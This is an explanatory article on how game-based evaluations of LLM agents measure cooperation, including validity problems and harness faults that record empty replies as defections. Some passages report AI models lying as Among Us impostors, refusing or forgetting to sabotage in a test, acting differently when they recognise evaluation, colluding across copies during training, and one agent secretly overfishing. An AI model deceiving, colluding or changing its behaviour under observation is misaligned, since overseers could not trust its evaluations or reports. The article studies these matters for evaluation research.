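# Whether game-based evaluations of AI agents measure collaboration

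## Games as tests of AI cooperation, and the doubt about them

Game-based evaluations test whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can work with others. Researchers place two or more AI agents in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, record each agent's choices, and use them to score cooperation. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. Because a model alone can only write, an *LLM agent* combines it with a program that lets it observe a setting and act in it. The program assembles the model's prompt, reads the reply, carries out the action named there and feeds back the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness.

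A *multi-agent evaluation* is a test in which two or more separately identified LLM agents interact with each other or with a shared environment. The agents can all be the same model, as long as each has its own name in its prompt, such as "Player 1" or "Player 2", and its own message history.

A *game*, in the technical sense, has fixed players, permitted actions and payoffs, and each player's result depends on what the others do. Researchers used games to test cooperation before language models existed. *CoopEval* (2026) traces this practice from Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980, through agents trained by trial and error, to a 2024 competition for language models. It also introduces a benchmark, a standard test with a scoring rule, that puts LLM agents through four games. All four are *social dilemmas*, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse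 if everyone does so. *Cooperation* here means acting so that others or the group benefit, even when selfish action would give the player a higher payoff.

### A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0

Two players, A and B, choose at the same moment between "cooperate" and "defect". Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use what they call the traditional payoffs, with A's points given first:

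| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and can work this out without knowing anything about B's character. B's payoffs are the same, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

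Mutual defection is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone to defection rises from 3 to 5. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, even though both players would do better if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed the puzzle at the Rand Corporation in 1950, seem to have been interested in it because they saw it as a counterexample to the claim that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

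Repeating the game changes the expected scores, because a move can now affect what the partner does next. Suppose B plays *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose also that each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, which makes ten rounds on average. A can then expect 30 points from always cooperating, about 26 from alternating between defection and cooperation (5, 0, 5, 0 and so on), and 14 from always defecting (5 once, then 1 per round). Against tit for tat, even a selfish A therefore does best by always cooperating, unless the chance of another round falls below two in three.

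In theory, a known last round undoes this. If both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, nothing follows round ten, so both defect there. Round nine then cannot influence round ten, so both defect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not play like that, and the encyclopedia entry reports little difference between human behaviour in long games of fixed length and in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Still, an evaluator who tells the agents how many rounds remain has set them a different problem from one who does not, even if the payoff table is the same.

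Theory also doesn't supply a correct score for the open-ended game. Constant defection by both sides is still an equilibrium, but by a result known as the folk theorem, for any fraction of rounds from none to all, some equilibrium has the players cooperating with each other in exactly that fraction. A 40% cooperation rate is therefore not by itself evidence that a pair of agents has made a mistake.

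### Other games in common use

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Each player secretly decides how many of their tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With four players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of two, a player gets back only half of each token they contribute. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20 tokens. If one player keeps all 10 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15 each.

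In a *shared-resource game*, the players draw on a stock that regrows, such as fish in a lake or grass on a common. Players earn more now by taking more, but if the group takes faster than the stock can recover, everyone's income ends. Unlike the two-player table, this game requires agents to judge how much regrows, so a well-intentioned agent can still empty the lake by misjudging it.

The *pure coordination game* involves no temptation. Two players win if they choose the same option and get nothing if they differ, as when two people meet in a corridor and must each pick a side. The game has two equally good equilibria, and the difficulty is settling on the same one. *Coordination* means fitting one's actions to those of others, whether or not interests conflict. Some games combine this difficulty with a conflict of interest. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players would rather attend the same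 concert than go separately, but each prefers a different composer.

LLMs have done much worse at Bach or Stravinsky than at the prisoner's dilemma. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 chose its own favourite option in every round, although it could predict, when asked, the turn-taking that human players usually adopt. From this and similar studies they conclude that LLMs cooperate readily but coordinate poorly. Much of the evidence comes from models several generations old, so it is weak evidence about current agents. It does show that a model can score high on cooperation and low on coordination. *Collaboration*, working with others towards a shared result, requires both, along with skill at the task.

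*Social deduction games*, such as Werewolf and Avalon, assign players to secret teams. Some players know who is on which side and must hide that knowledge, while the others try to identify the teams from what players say and how they vote. To win, players have to cooperate with their teammates and deceive their opponents.

### Why researchers use games, and which ones they have used

Researchers use games to test AI cooperation largely because games are convenient. The rules are fixed, so another laboratory can run the same test, and a program can add up the points without a human judge. Games like the prisoner's dilemma also define which move is cooperative, whereas in a team of agents writing software, it may be hard to tell whether a long message to a colleague helped or got in the way.

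In one test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They could score the answers exactly by running the code, but few questions about teamwork can be checked this way.

The choice of games has been uneven. A literature survey written for a college class, with references running into 2025, found 32 papers that presented multi-agent evaluations of LLMs. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together well. Roughly half covered conflict between agents with partly opposed goals, often through simple economic games. Only 5 measured collusion, meaning undesirable cooperation, and all 5 relied on party games (Avalon or Werewolf in three, word-guessing games in two). A paper could count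 in more than one category.

Those numbers are approximate. The author took the first 500 results of a Google Scholar keyword search, had OpenAI's o1 model cut them to 85, and sorted those alone by hand, in many cases reading only the abstract. The last few papers came from references and a request to colleagues. The author warns that work published outside academic channels may be missing. The finding about party games matters more than the exact counts. Players of Avalon are supposed to deceive each other, so an agent that lies well has shown that it *could* collude, but the author doubts that such a game reveals much about whether it *would*.

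More games have appeared since, but they remain rare among the tests that model developers and buyers look at. In April 2026, *CoopEval* reviewed several public leaderboards, which together track hundreds of benchmarks, and found only two entries on multi-agent systems: Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, and a group of tests of financial knowledge.

### What a score is evidence of

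A written driving test is meant to measure whether someone can drive safely. Safe driving can't be measured directly on paper, so the examiner counts correct answers about road signs and stopping distances. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure, which here means whether a high mark reflects safe driving. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which the score forecasts behaviour outside the test, which one could check by counting candidates' accidents over the next few years. *Discriminant validity* is the degree to which the test avoids measuring other qualities. If marks depend more on reading speed than on driving ability, the test has a problem, even if its questions look sensible. *Convergent validity* is the degree to which scores agree with other tests of the same quality, such as an examiner's verdict after a drive through town.

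Psychologists developed these checks for traits such as personality, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model's capabilities, which, unlike height, can't be measured directly. Benchmark designers have been slow to adopt it. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

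A benchmark can fail the discriminant check for years without anyone noticing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but the rankings from its accuracy score were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. That score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed with each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

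The study excluded multi-turn tasks, including all repeated games, but similar problems could affect those games. A fishery game might rank models by their arithmetic rather than their ability to cooperate. Two games that both give the agent a payoff table might produce similar results because they share that format.

Prisoner's dilemma tournaments give reason for caution about predictive validity. Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second against entrants who had all seen the results of the first, and Axelrod concluded that strategies should be nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. But when others ran a close replica two decades later, tit for tat finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Other work found that rankings among simple strategies change with the exact payoffs, even when the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Since a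 result may not carry over from one tournament to the next, applying it to a procurement office or a software team requires separate evidence.

Game-based evaluation is open to doubt because a single move reveals little about why an agent made it, a concern the Cooperative AI Foundation has also raised about game experiments. Suppose an agent chooses "cooperate" in all ten rounds against a partner that does the same. The agent may be willing to cooperate, understanding that defection would earn it 5 points but giving up the extra points for the sake of the joint result. It may be acting out of habit, if training that rewards agreeable answers has left it leaning towards the agreeable word whatever the payoffs. It may be confused, for instance if it has misread the table and thinks cooperation is the move worth 5. Or it may have recognised a textbook puzzle and be reproducing the textbook's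 advice.

Pairing the agent with tit for tat would not help to tell these four explanations apart. Any two strategies that never defect first will cooperate with it in every round, so an evaluator reading the transcript could not distinguish them. Yet the explanations lead to different expectations outside the game. A willing agent might interrupt its own work to send a colleague a file they need. There is no reason to expect this of an agent that has only learned what to write under the heading "prisoner's dilemma", and even inside the game its choice may change with the wording.

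Defection is just as ambiguous. In a single round, defecting is the standard game-theoretic choice, and an agent told to maximise its points is following instructions when it defects. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also object to treating generosity as the mark of a good agent, since an agent managing someone's bank account should not give the money away unasked.

Earlier research gives more reason to worry about recognition than about the other three explanations. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" returned 49,600 results in 2018, according to the encyclopedia, and a model trained on large parts of the written record will have been trained on many descriptions of the game. A similar concern arose when LLMs passed a test devised for children, which asks where a boy will look for chocolate that his mother moved while he was out. Critics pointed out that the test and its answers were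 widely available online, and, as van Duijn and colleagues recount, small changes to the story, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors, sharply reduced performance.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have evidence that partly counters this doubt. When they replaced every name in the strategy programs with a meaningless string, the best model, o4-mini, still judged 84.2% of the programs correctly, against 87.6% with the names in place, so it was evidently following the logic of the code and not just recognising the words "tit for tat". But the logic of a famous strategy may be familiar too, and predicting what a program will do is a different task from choosing one's own move. They said they added a second game to their experiments on play, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid, because strategies like tit for tat are heavily represented in training data.

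## Deciding what to measure and choosing the kind of test

Suppose a company wants five purchasing agents to share one budget, and a supplier reports that its model cooperated in 95% of rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even if the figure is accurate, it may be of little use, because the company wants to know about more than how the model plays that game. An evaluator must decide what claim the result should support before deciding whether to use a game and which one.

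### Three levels of claim

The narrowest claim is about how often a model cooperated in one game, given specific instructions, payoffs and *co-players* (the other agents, humans or scripted programs in the game). *CoopEval* mainly supports claims of this kind, because its more than 50,000 decisions come from one standard prompt format, which tells each model to maximise its own points. Even within one game, an agent's average payoff depends on who else is in the pool, so a model's rank can change when a new competitor joins.

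A broader claim, such as one about cooperative intelligence, covers how a model behaves across social situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), a paper on a contest between agents, argues that assessing cooperative intelligence requires diverse co-players, incentives and social roles. *SocialGym* (2026) tested ten LLMs on 22 social games and found that their strengths varied with the setting and the role, so one game can't stand in for the rest. All 22 games have fixed rules and a clear result, though, and it is unknown whether the same abilities help in settling a disagreement or building trust over months.

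The company is asking about a third level, how well agents will work together in use. The answer depends on the job, the group and its rules as well as on the model. The model's general ability is a poor guide to the answer. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of a model worked together for 20 rounds in a setting where helping carried no penalty for the helper. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and the group's result was only 0.16, though eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely.

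### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A claim at any of these levels can be about capability or propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines a *capability* as what a system can do and a *propensity* as what it tends to do. A purchasing agent may be able to hide an overspend from its colleagues but never do so. Another may always be willing to report overspends but fail to notice them.

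Social deduction games show how easily an evaluator can confuse the two. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had LLM agents play a text version of the video game of that name. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote out two impostors, who try to kill crewmates without being caught. The prompts gave the rules but no examples of deception, and the impostors devised their own lies and diversions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models and rated each model's play as an impostor with *Deception Elo*, adapted from chess ratings. If the impostor's rating is R<sub>i</sub> and the crewmates' average is R<sub>c</sub>, its expected chance of winning is

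1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>).

An impostor rated 200 points above the crew should therefore win about 76% of the time. It gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

As with Avalon, a high rating shows that a model can deceive, not that it is inclined to, because an impostor that tells the truth about itself loses. In a separate set of 400 games between two of the models, agents playing as crewmates almost never lied, so the lying depended on the role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore present Deception Elo as a measure of capability.

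A lie told in an assigned role may not be an attempt to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt in which a secret service agent must answer the President's questions about a security breach. The model assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, and compare such answers to an actor's lines. A test of a model's propensity to deceive has to let the model choose whether to do so. Taylor and Bergen (2025) also distinguish deceiving on request from deceiving unprompted in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*

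A low score is no easier to interpret. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes running a sabotage game in the AI Village, a project where several AI agents work alongside one another. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to. A count of successful sabotage would not distinguish forgetting from refusing.

Propensities also need a different kind of scale. More capability is normally better, but an agent can be too trusting or too suspicious. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as likely when a propensity lies within an "ideal band", and less likely on either side of it. The study shifted the propensities of six model families up or down. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. By the ideal-band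 reasoning, a leaderboard should not give 100% cooperation the top score, because that ranks an agent that anyone can exploit above one that stops giving to a cheat.

### Four kinds of test

*Matrix games*, such as the prisoner's dilemma, offer a few actions and a table of payoffs. Their great advantage is control, because an evaluator can change one payoff or one word, run the game thousands of times and attribute any difference to that change. More elaborate settings make the cause of a failure harder to identify. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, point out that a team may do badly in a household simulator because its agents failed to coordinate or because the scene was too complex for them. They built a simpler environment, still richer than a matrix game, in which agents only choose targets, without talking. In one version, two agents had to collect balls, and a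 ball counted only if exactly one of them picked it. Two copies of the same model, with sampling randomness switched off, kept choosing the same ball and never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Selfishness can't explain this result, since neither agent had anything to gain from a collision. Van Duijn and colleagues make the general point that failure in a game without conflicting interests indicates poor coordination, while failure in a social dilemma is harder to interpret.

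*Simulated societies* put agents in a shared world for many rounds, where they can remember past events and talk to each other. Promises, norms and punishments have time to develop, which a single-move game doesn't allow. But many things vary at once, and one early remark can change the rest of the run, so each run is more like a case study than a measurement.

*Tests of single traits* isolate one quality, such as altruism or the ability to predict a partner. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026), for example, a model has 9 credits, owes 10 for upkeep at the end of the round, and will be shut down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses among packages of work that earn different amounts for itself and for a second model. The second model never learns of the choice, so the first has no reason to expect a favour in return. The evaluator can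 then repeat the test but let the second model learn of the choice. If the first model becomes more generous, some of that generosity was probably meant to earn a favour. Trait tests are easy enough to repeat with many different stories, which makes the result less likely to depend on any one of them.

*Work tasks* give a group a job that someone might want done. CooperBench, for example, has coding agents work on the same software. The result means something outside the test because the program either runs or doesn't. However, a team may fail because its members can't code, so an evaluator needs a *solo baseline*, the result of one agent doing the whole job alone, to see what the team adds or loses. Even a good result applies most directly to the kind of work tested.

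A matrix game may be enough to support a claim about one game. To support a claim about agents in use, it makes sense to start with a work task and use the other three kinds of test to help explain its result. Simulated societies are the hardest kind to classify because they resemble real life but are still games.

### GovSim, a simulated fishery

Several later studies have built on *GovSim*, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, placed five agents, all running on the same model, around a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

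1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once.
2. The program tells everyone what each agent caught.
3. The agents talk freely.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The simulation lasts 12 months, or until fewer than 5 tons are left. From a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Taking slightly more soon empties the lake. If each agent takes 12 tons a month, the first month's catch leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the lake holds less than the 60 tons the agents would take.

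*Survival time* is the number of months the stock lasts, and *survival rate* is the share of runs that reach month 12. Piatti and colleagues also recorded the total catch, how equally the agents shared it, how often an agent took too much, and *efficiency*, the catch as a percentage of the largest sustainable one. Survival alone would not show whether agents were too cautious. In a later replication, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both survived every run, but GPT-4o's efficiency was only 59%, compared with 100% for GPT-4-turbo.

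The instructions avoided nudging agents towards either greed or cooperation. Besides the fishery, there were two scenarios with the same mathematics: a pasture with sheep and a river that factories pollute. Of 15 models, GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3% across the three scenarios and an average survival time of 9.3 months. Claude 3 Opus reached 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo 40%. Most of the others never lasted the year and typically ruined the resource in the first month, before the agents had spoken to each other. Among the four most successful models, cutting off conversation raised overuse by 22%. The models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about today's strongest agents.

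Piatti and colleagues added two tests of what kept a group cooperating. In the first, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, although in some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The second test used *universalization*, a principle from moral philosophy in which people judge an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Average survival rose by four months.

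The added sentence stated the sustainable limit as well as raising a moral question, so the agents no longer had to calculate the limit themselves. Their improvement therefore doesn't show that moral reasoning made them more cooperative. An agent that already wanted to preserve the lake but had misjudged how much it could take would have improved just as much. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could give one group only the limit and another only the moral question.

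Other results from the same study make the arithmetic explanation more plausible. Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems to solve alone. In one set, the model had to work out the sustainable limit using its own expectation of what the other fishers would do. Accuracy on that set accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models, and accuracy on another set, where the model only had to choose a sustainable catch, accounted for 92%. These results give some support to the suspicion that a fishery game might rank models by their reasoning, although the strongest models could also have differed in other ways that helped them.

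*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model. Every model it retested passed or failed as before. DeepSeek-V3, new to the test, survived all 12 months without help. GPT-4o-mini, also new, emptied the lake in the first month, but with the universalization sentence it survived the full year and took the largest possible catch. Two small Llama 2 models failed in the first month even with the sentence.

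More recent models don't always sustain the fishery either. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery where each agent needs seven tons of fish a round and is permanently eliminated if it can't cover a shortfall from savings. When fish were plentiful, groups completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. The similarity to GPT-4o's earlier figure is a coincidence, because the rules, the measure and the mix of models all differ. When agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, the figure rose to 75%, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In a lake with too few fish to feed five agents, laws hardly helped, and only 2.5% of runs ended without anyone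 starving.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's objections

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped fund GovSim, has since become sceptical of using such experiments as evaluations. Its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, raises four objections.

The settings in game-based evaluations are too simple to support conclusions about complicated ones. Adding complexity doesn't solve this, because it makes cooperativeness harder to distinguish from general reasoning ability. GovSim has both problems. Its simulated lake is far simpler than a real fishery, but complex enough that skill at arithmetic affects the score.

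Agents' behaviour also depends heavily on context, including details that have nothing to do with the payoffs, and their training data probably included the classic games. Curvo and colleagues retold the fishery game as a shared house filling with rubbish, keeping the mathematics the same. Of the eight models that had emptied the lake and were then tested on the new story, five got through all 12 months in every run. In one of Rehm's tests, the share of agents voting for their own removal from the group ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single added sentence. Perrault and Wilder likewise report that current models don't have very "sticky" dispositions, and expect any one set of their results to have limited value for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

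The third objection is that LLM agents pursue goals weakly. An agent that cooperates because it hasn't worked out how to profit from defecting may stop once it becomes more competent, so its present good behaviour could be falsely reassuring. This objection is probably the most dated. Perrault and Wilder discuss recent security incidents in which OpenAI models worked together during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual agent's chance of completing its own task. Weak goal pursuit doesn't easily explain this behaviour, but the agents' motive is unclear. They may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or expected other copies to achieve something they wanted themselves.

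Finally, an agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This *evaluation awareness* could be especially likely in a simulated fishing village, which is unlike anything most agents encounter in use.

These objections don't refute the narrowest claim, for example that a model emptied the lake in five runs out of five. They apply when someone infers either of the two broader claims from it. The second and fourth objections also affect many tests that aren't games.

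### Replacing scenarios with traits

Instead of scoring whole scenarios, the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring the properties of agents that lead to good or bad outcomes. Participants at a 2025 retreat helped to draw up a list of 27, in five clusters:

| Cluster | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Does the agent help others at a cost to itself? How heavily does it discount later rewards? |
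| Modelling itself and others | Can it predict how others will respond? Can it judge whom to trust? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep costly promises? Can it deceive or threaten effectively? |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Does it notice and follow a group's norms? Does it penalise those who break them? |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Does it pursue goals consistently? How easily can others exploit it? |

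The list doesn't sort traits into good and bad, since skill at making threats, for example, might protect one group and seriously harm another. The distinction between capability and propensity is still needed, because several traits, including deception, have both a capability version and a propensity version.

For the proposal to succeed, researchers must both establish how a trait affects what happens in a group and measure how much of the trait an agent has. Tilli gives GovSim's universalization result as an example of the first, but that result doesn't isolate a trait, because the prompt changed both the agents' reasoning and the information they had. Tilli also concedes that earlier analysis may lose its value if researchers have left out or badly defined an important property. Simulations therefore keep a role in the proposal. Researchers can use agents' measured traits to predict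 how a group will fare, then run the group to check the prediction.

Some evidence favours the proposal. Models' scores on GovSim's short problems, which each model solved alone, correlated with how long groups of that model survived. But those groups all had the same rules and consisted of identical agents, and prediction gets harder when either condition changes. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elected leaders to a version of GovSim, and survival time rose by 128.6%. A group's success can therefore depend heavily on its institutions, which tests of its members in isolation don't measure. The mix of agents matters too. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), one agent that secretly overfished could ruin a lake that the others were managing well.

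Mixed groups also don't behave like an average of their members. Alone, groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents survived the year and groups of GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed in the first month. When Curvo and colleagues put four DeepSeek-V3 agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the group survived every run, because GPT-4o-mini overfished at first and then cut back when the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group of five, one run in three survived. With three, every run ended in the first month. GPT-4o-mini's willingness to cut back therefore helped only when there were few enough overfishers for the group to last past the first month.

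Groups can also depart from their members' preferences in an even simpler game. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same one of two words. Agents remembered only their recent encounters. A single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly the same individual leanings between "her" and "his", but groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two. Measuring only the agents' starting preferences would have led an evaluator to predict the opposite of some of these results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) collects related findings, including debates in which agents gave up correct answers.

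Yet Flint and colleagues could predict the groups' behaviour from measurements of single agents. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then simulated populations from those probabilities. The simulations closely matched groups of actual LLM agents. An agent's preference before any interaction failed to predict the group's behaviour, but a complete record of how the agent responds to others, together with the rules for who meets whom, was enough.

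Researchers can use a list of traits to predict a group's behaviour only if the traits describe how agents respond to others and the forecast accounts for the group's size, membership and rules. When agents choose between two words and have a short memory, researchers can measure their response to every possible history. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have far too many possible histories to test, so a trait score has to summarise their responses. Trait tests could help the company with five purchasing agents choose a model and identify what might go wrong. It would still need to run five agents together under its intended spending rules and compare the result with a forecast written beforehand.

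## Checking that the recorded moves are the models' own choices

To check a forecast about five purchasing agents, an evaluator needs a record of what the agents did. Several programs produce that record, and a fault in any of them can put moves in it that no model chose. The evaluator has to rule out such faults before interpreting the moves.

### From a prompt to a recorded move

In a typical game, each move passes through five steps:

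1. The harness sends the model a prompt with the rules, the history of play and the required answer format. It also sets a *token limit*, a cap on how much text the model may produce (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).
2. The model replies.
3. A *parser*, the program that extracts the move, searches the reply for an action.
4. If the parser finds none, the harness may ask again. If that fails too, it enters a *fallback*, a move fixed in advance, so that the game can go on.
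5. A scoring program adds up the points, usually treating a fallback like any other move.

A model that reasons before it answers can reach its token limit and return no answer, because the reasoning counts towards the limit even when the user can't see it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens. OpenAI's service labels a cut-off reply "incomplete", so a harness can detect the problem if it is programmed to check for that label.

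The fallback move that a harness records for an empty reply can change how models rank. Suppose a model is asked for 100 moves in a prisoner's dilemma. It answers 80 times and cooperates in 72 of those answers, or 90%. The other 20 replies are empty. If the fallback is defection, the model's recorded cooperation rate is 72%. If the fallback is cooperation, the rate is 92%, and with a coin toss it would be about 82%. A second model that always answers and cooperates 80% of the time would rank above the first if the fallback is defection and below it if the fallback is cooperation.

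In general, if *f* is the share of fallbacks, *c* the cooperation rate in real replies and *d* the cooperation rate of the fallback itself (0 for defection, 1 for cooperation), then

recorded rate = (1 − *f*) × *c* + *f* × *d*.

Leaving out the empty replies gives a rate of 90%, which is a good estimate only if the missing moves would have resembled the others. Without that assumption, the evaluator knows only that the rate is between 72% and 92%.

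### A benchmark that recorded silence as defection

The best-documented case is a correction that two researchers made to their own work. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, ran 1,855 games between seven models to test how well models reason about other players. There were four main games:

- In a bluffing game, each player secretly receives a number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge.
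- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can exchange messages before each round.
- In a word game, two players start from different words and try to name the same one.
- In a clue game, one player hints at one of six scenes and predicts how confident the partner will be in guessing it.

A sealed-bid auction served as a control, because a player can bid well there without modelling the opponent's mind.

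The harness allowed 1,024 tokens per reply. Moonshot AI's developer guide, *Using Thinking Models*, recommends at least 16,000 for Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the seven models. In the prisoner's dilemma, 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 replies were empty, and the parser recorded each one as a defection. The model's cooperation appeared to fall from 77% to 5% over a game.

That one model was enough to bend the average for all seven:

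| Rounds | Non-empty replies | Cooperation in those replies | Cooperation as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,518 of 1,600 | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| 3–4 | 1,441 of 1,600 | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| 5–6 | 1,398 of 1,600 | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| 7–8 | 1,368 of 1,600 | 93.0% | 79.5% |
| 9–10 | 1,361 of 1,600 | 89.4% | 76.1% |
| 11–15 | 3,397 of 4,000 | 89.5% | 76.0% |

The recorded rate drops by almost 14 percentage points, while the rate in real replies drops by 5. Most of the apparent decline comes from empty replies, whose share rises from 5% to 15%. Kimi K2 produced all but 19 of the 1,517 empty replies in the table. It is unclear why it gave empty replies more often in later rounds, though a longer history of play may have led to longer reasoning.

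Leaving out the empty replies doesn't fully repair the data. In rounds 11 to 15, the true rate could be anywhere from 76% to 91%, depending on what the missing moves would have been. The real replies may be affected too, because a partner that saw a false defection in its history could have retaliated with a genuine one. Only a new run with a higher limit would remove that effect. Such a run seems feasible, because Kimi K2.5, the model's successor, returned no empty replies when Pechon-Elkins and Chun later tried it in the bluffing game.

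In the first version of the study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun also gave each model a rationality score, which they later withdrew. The score is 0 for random choice and rises as a model more reliably picks the options that pay more. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2 scored 1.10 and every other model scored about 0. Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggested that sustaining cooperation might require the explicit step-by-step reasoning that only Kimi K2 used. But defection pays more than cooperation in any single round, so a long run of automatic defections looks like rational play.

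### Ratings that followed the missing replies

The first version rated the models in each game with Elo, the chess rating system that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used for their deception ratings. It reported a strong negative correlation (−0.95) between ratings in the clue game and ratings in the bluffing game, and interpreted this as a trade-off between empathy and adversarial reasoning. Comparing those ratings with the share of valid moves from the later audit suggests a more mundane explanation. A move counts as valid if the recorded action matches the one in the model's raw reply.

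| Model | Clue game: rating (valid moves) | Bluffing game: rating (valid moves) | Prisoner's dilemma: rating (valid moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1681 (14.0%) | 1187 (0.5%) | 1886 (21.7%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 1634 (76.4%) | 1258 (14.0%) | 1566 (99.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1581 (35.3%) | 1499 (80.5%) | 1415 (77.4%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1463 (100%) | 1571 (100%) | 1323 (100%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1406 (100%) | 1680 (100%) | 1436 (100%) |
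| GPT-4o-mini | 1386 (100%) | 1651 (100%) | 1320 (100%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1333 (100%) | 1687 (99.9%) | 1442 (100%) |

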